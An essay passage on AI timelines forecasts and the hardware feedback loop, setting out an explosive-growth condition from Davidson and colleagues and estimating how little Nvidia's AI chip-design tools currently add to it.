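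The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. All its authors say that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research.

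These forecasts hardly depend on AI-designed chips. At Rubin's pace, a processor that taped out in December 2026 would ship at the very end of 2027, so designers have already finished almost every chip that could matter to the forecasts. Making Nvidia's design tools twice as good would therefore barely change them. The supply of those chips does matter, because it determines how many experiments and AI researchers a company can run. A shortfall in HBM deliveries in 2027 could push the forecast dates back.

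The hardware loop would matter more if software progress stalled early. Davidson and colleagues describe a "bumpy" scenario in which software quickly improves by about three orders of magnitude, then slows, and further progress has to wait for better chips and more factories. They estimate a 75 percent chance that software and chip technology together would accelerate, higher than for either alone, because the r values of the loops add up. A software r of 0.8 wouldn't be enough for acceleration by itself, but a chip r of 1.6 would bring the total to 2.4.

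### How much of the loop Nvidia's tools cover

The chip technology loop assumes that AI does all the research at Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and the rest of the industry. Nvidia's tools do only part of the design work at one company. The closest thing to the full loop today is AlphaEvolve, in which Gemini improves circuits for the TPUs that train it, but people still do most of the work.

Partial automation can count for a lot in some models. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues give a condition for explosive growth:

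0.5 × (general research) + (production) + (software research) + 5 × (hardware research) > 1

Each term in brackets is the share of that work that AI has automated. Hardware research has by far the largest weight because its r is about 5, so automating a little over 20 percent of it would be enough on its own. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a 2026 paper by the same economists (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues), reports a simulation in which growth becomes infinite within six years if AI automates all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. In the 2025 formula, automating 5 percent of hardware research adds 0.25, more than automating the same share of general research and production combined.

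Nvidia's best-known speedup adds very little to the hardware term. Porting a cell library took about 0.2 percent of the labor for a new GPU. If every company in the industry automated an equal share of its research, the term would be 5 × 0.002, or 0.01. Larger savings at one company would still have a limited effect. If AI automated 30 percent of Nvidia's chip research and Nvidia did a fifth of the world's, the share for the whole industry would be 6 percent, and the term would be 0.3.

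The threshold is also probably too low for real chips. The 2025 slides list "time to build" and bottlenecks such as computing power and data among the things the model leaves out. The delay calculation shows that a loop can pass the threshold and still take years to produce much.

But counting labor may understate what design companies could do. Most of the 5,000-fold gain Dally described came from design choices that Nvidia could make without waiting for a better lithography machine. An AI good at finding such choices could strengthen the loop far more than its share of the labor suggests, though Nvidia hasn't yet published an example of such an AI.
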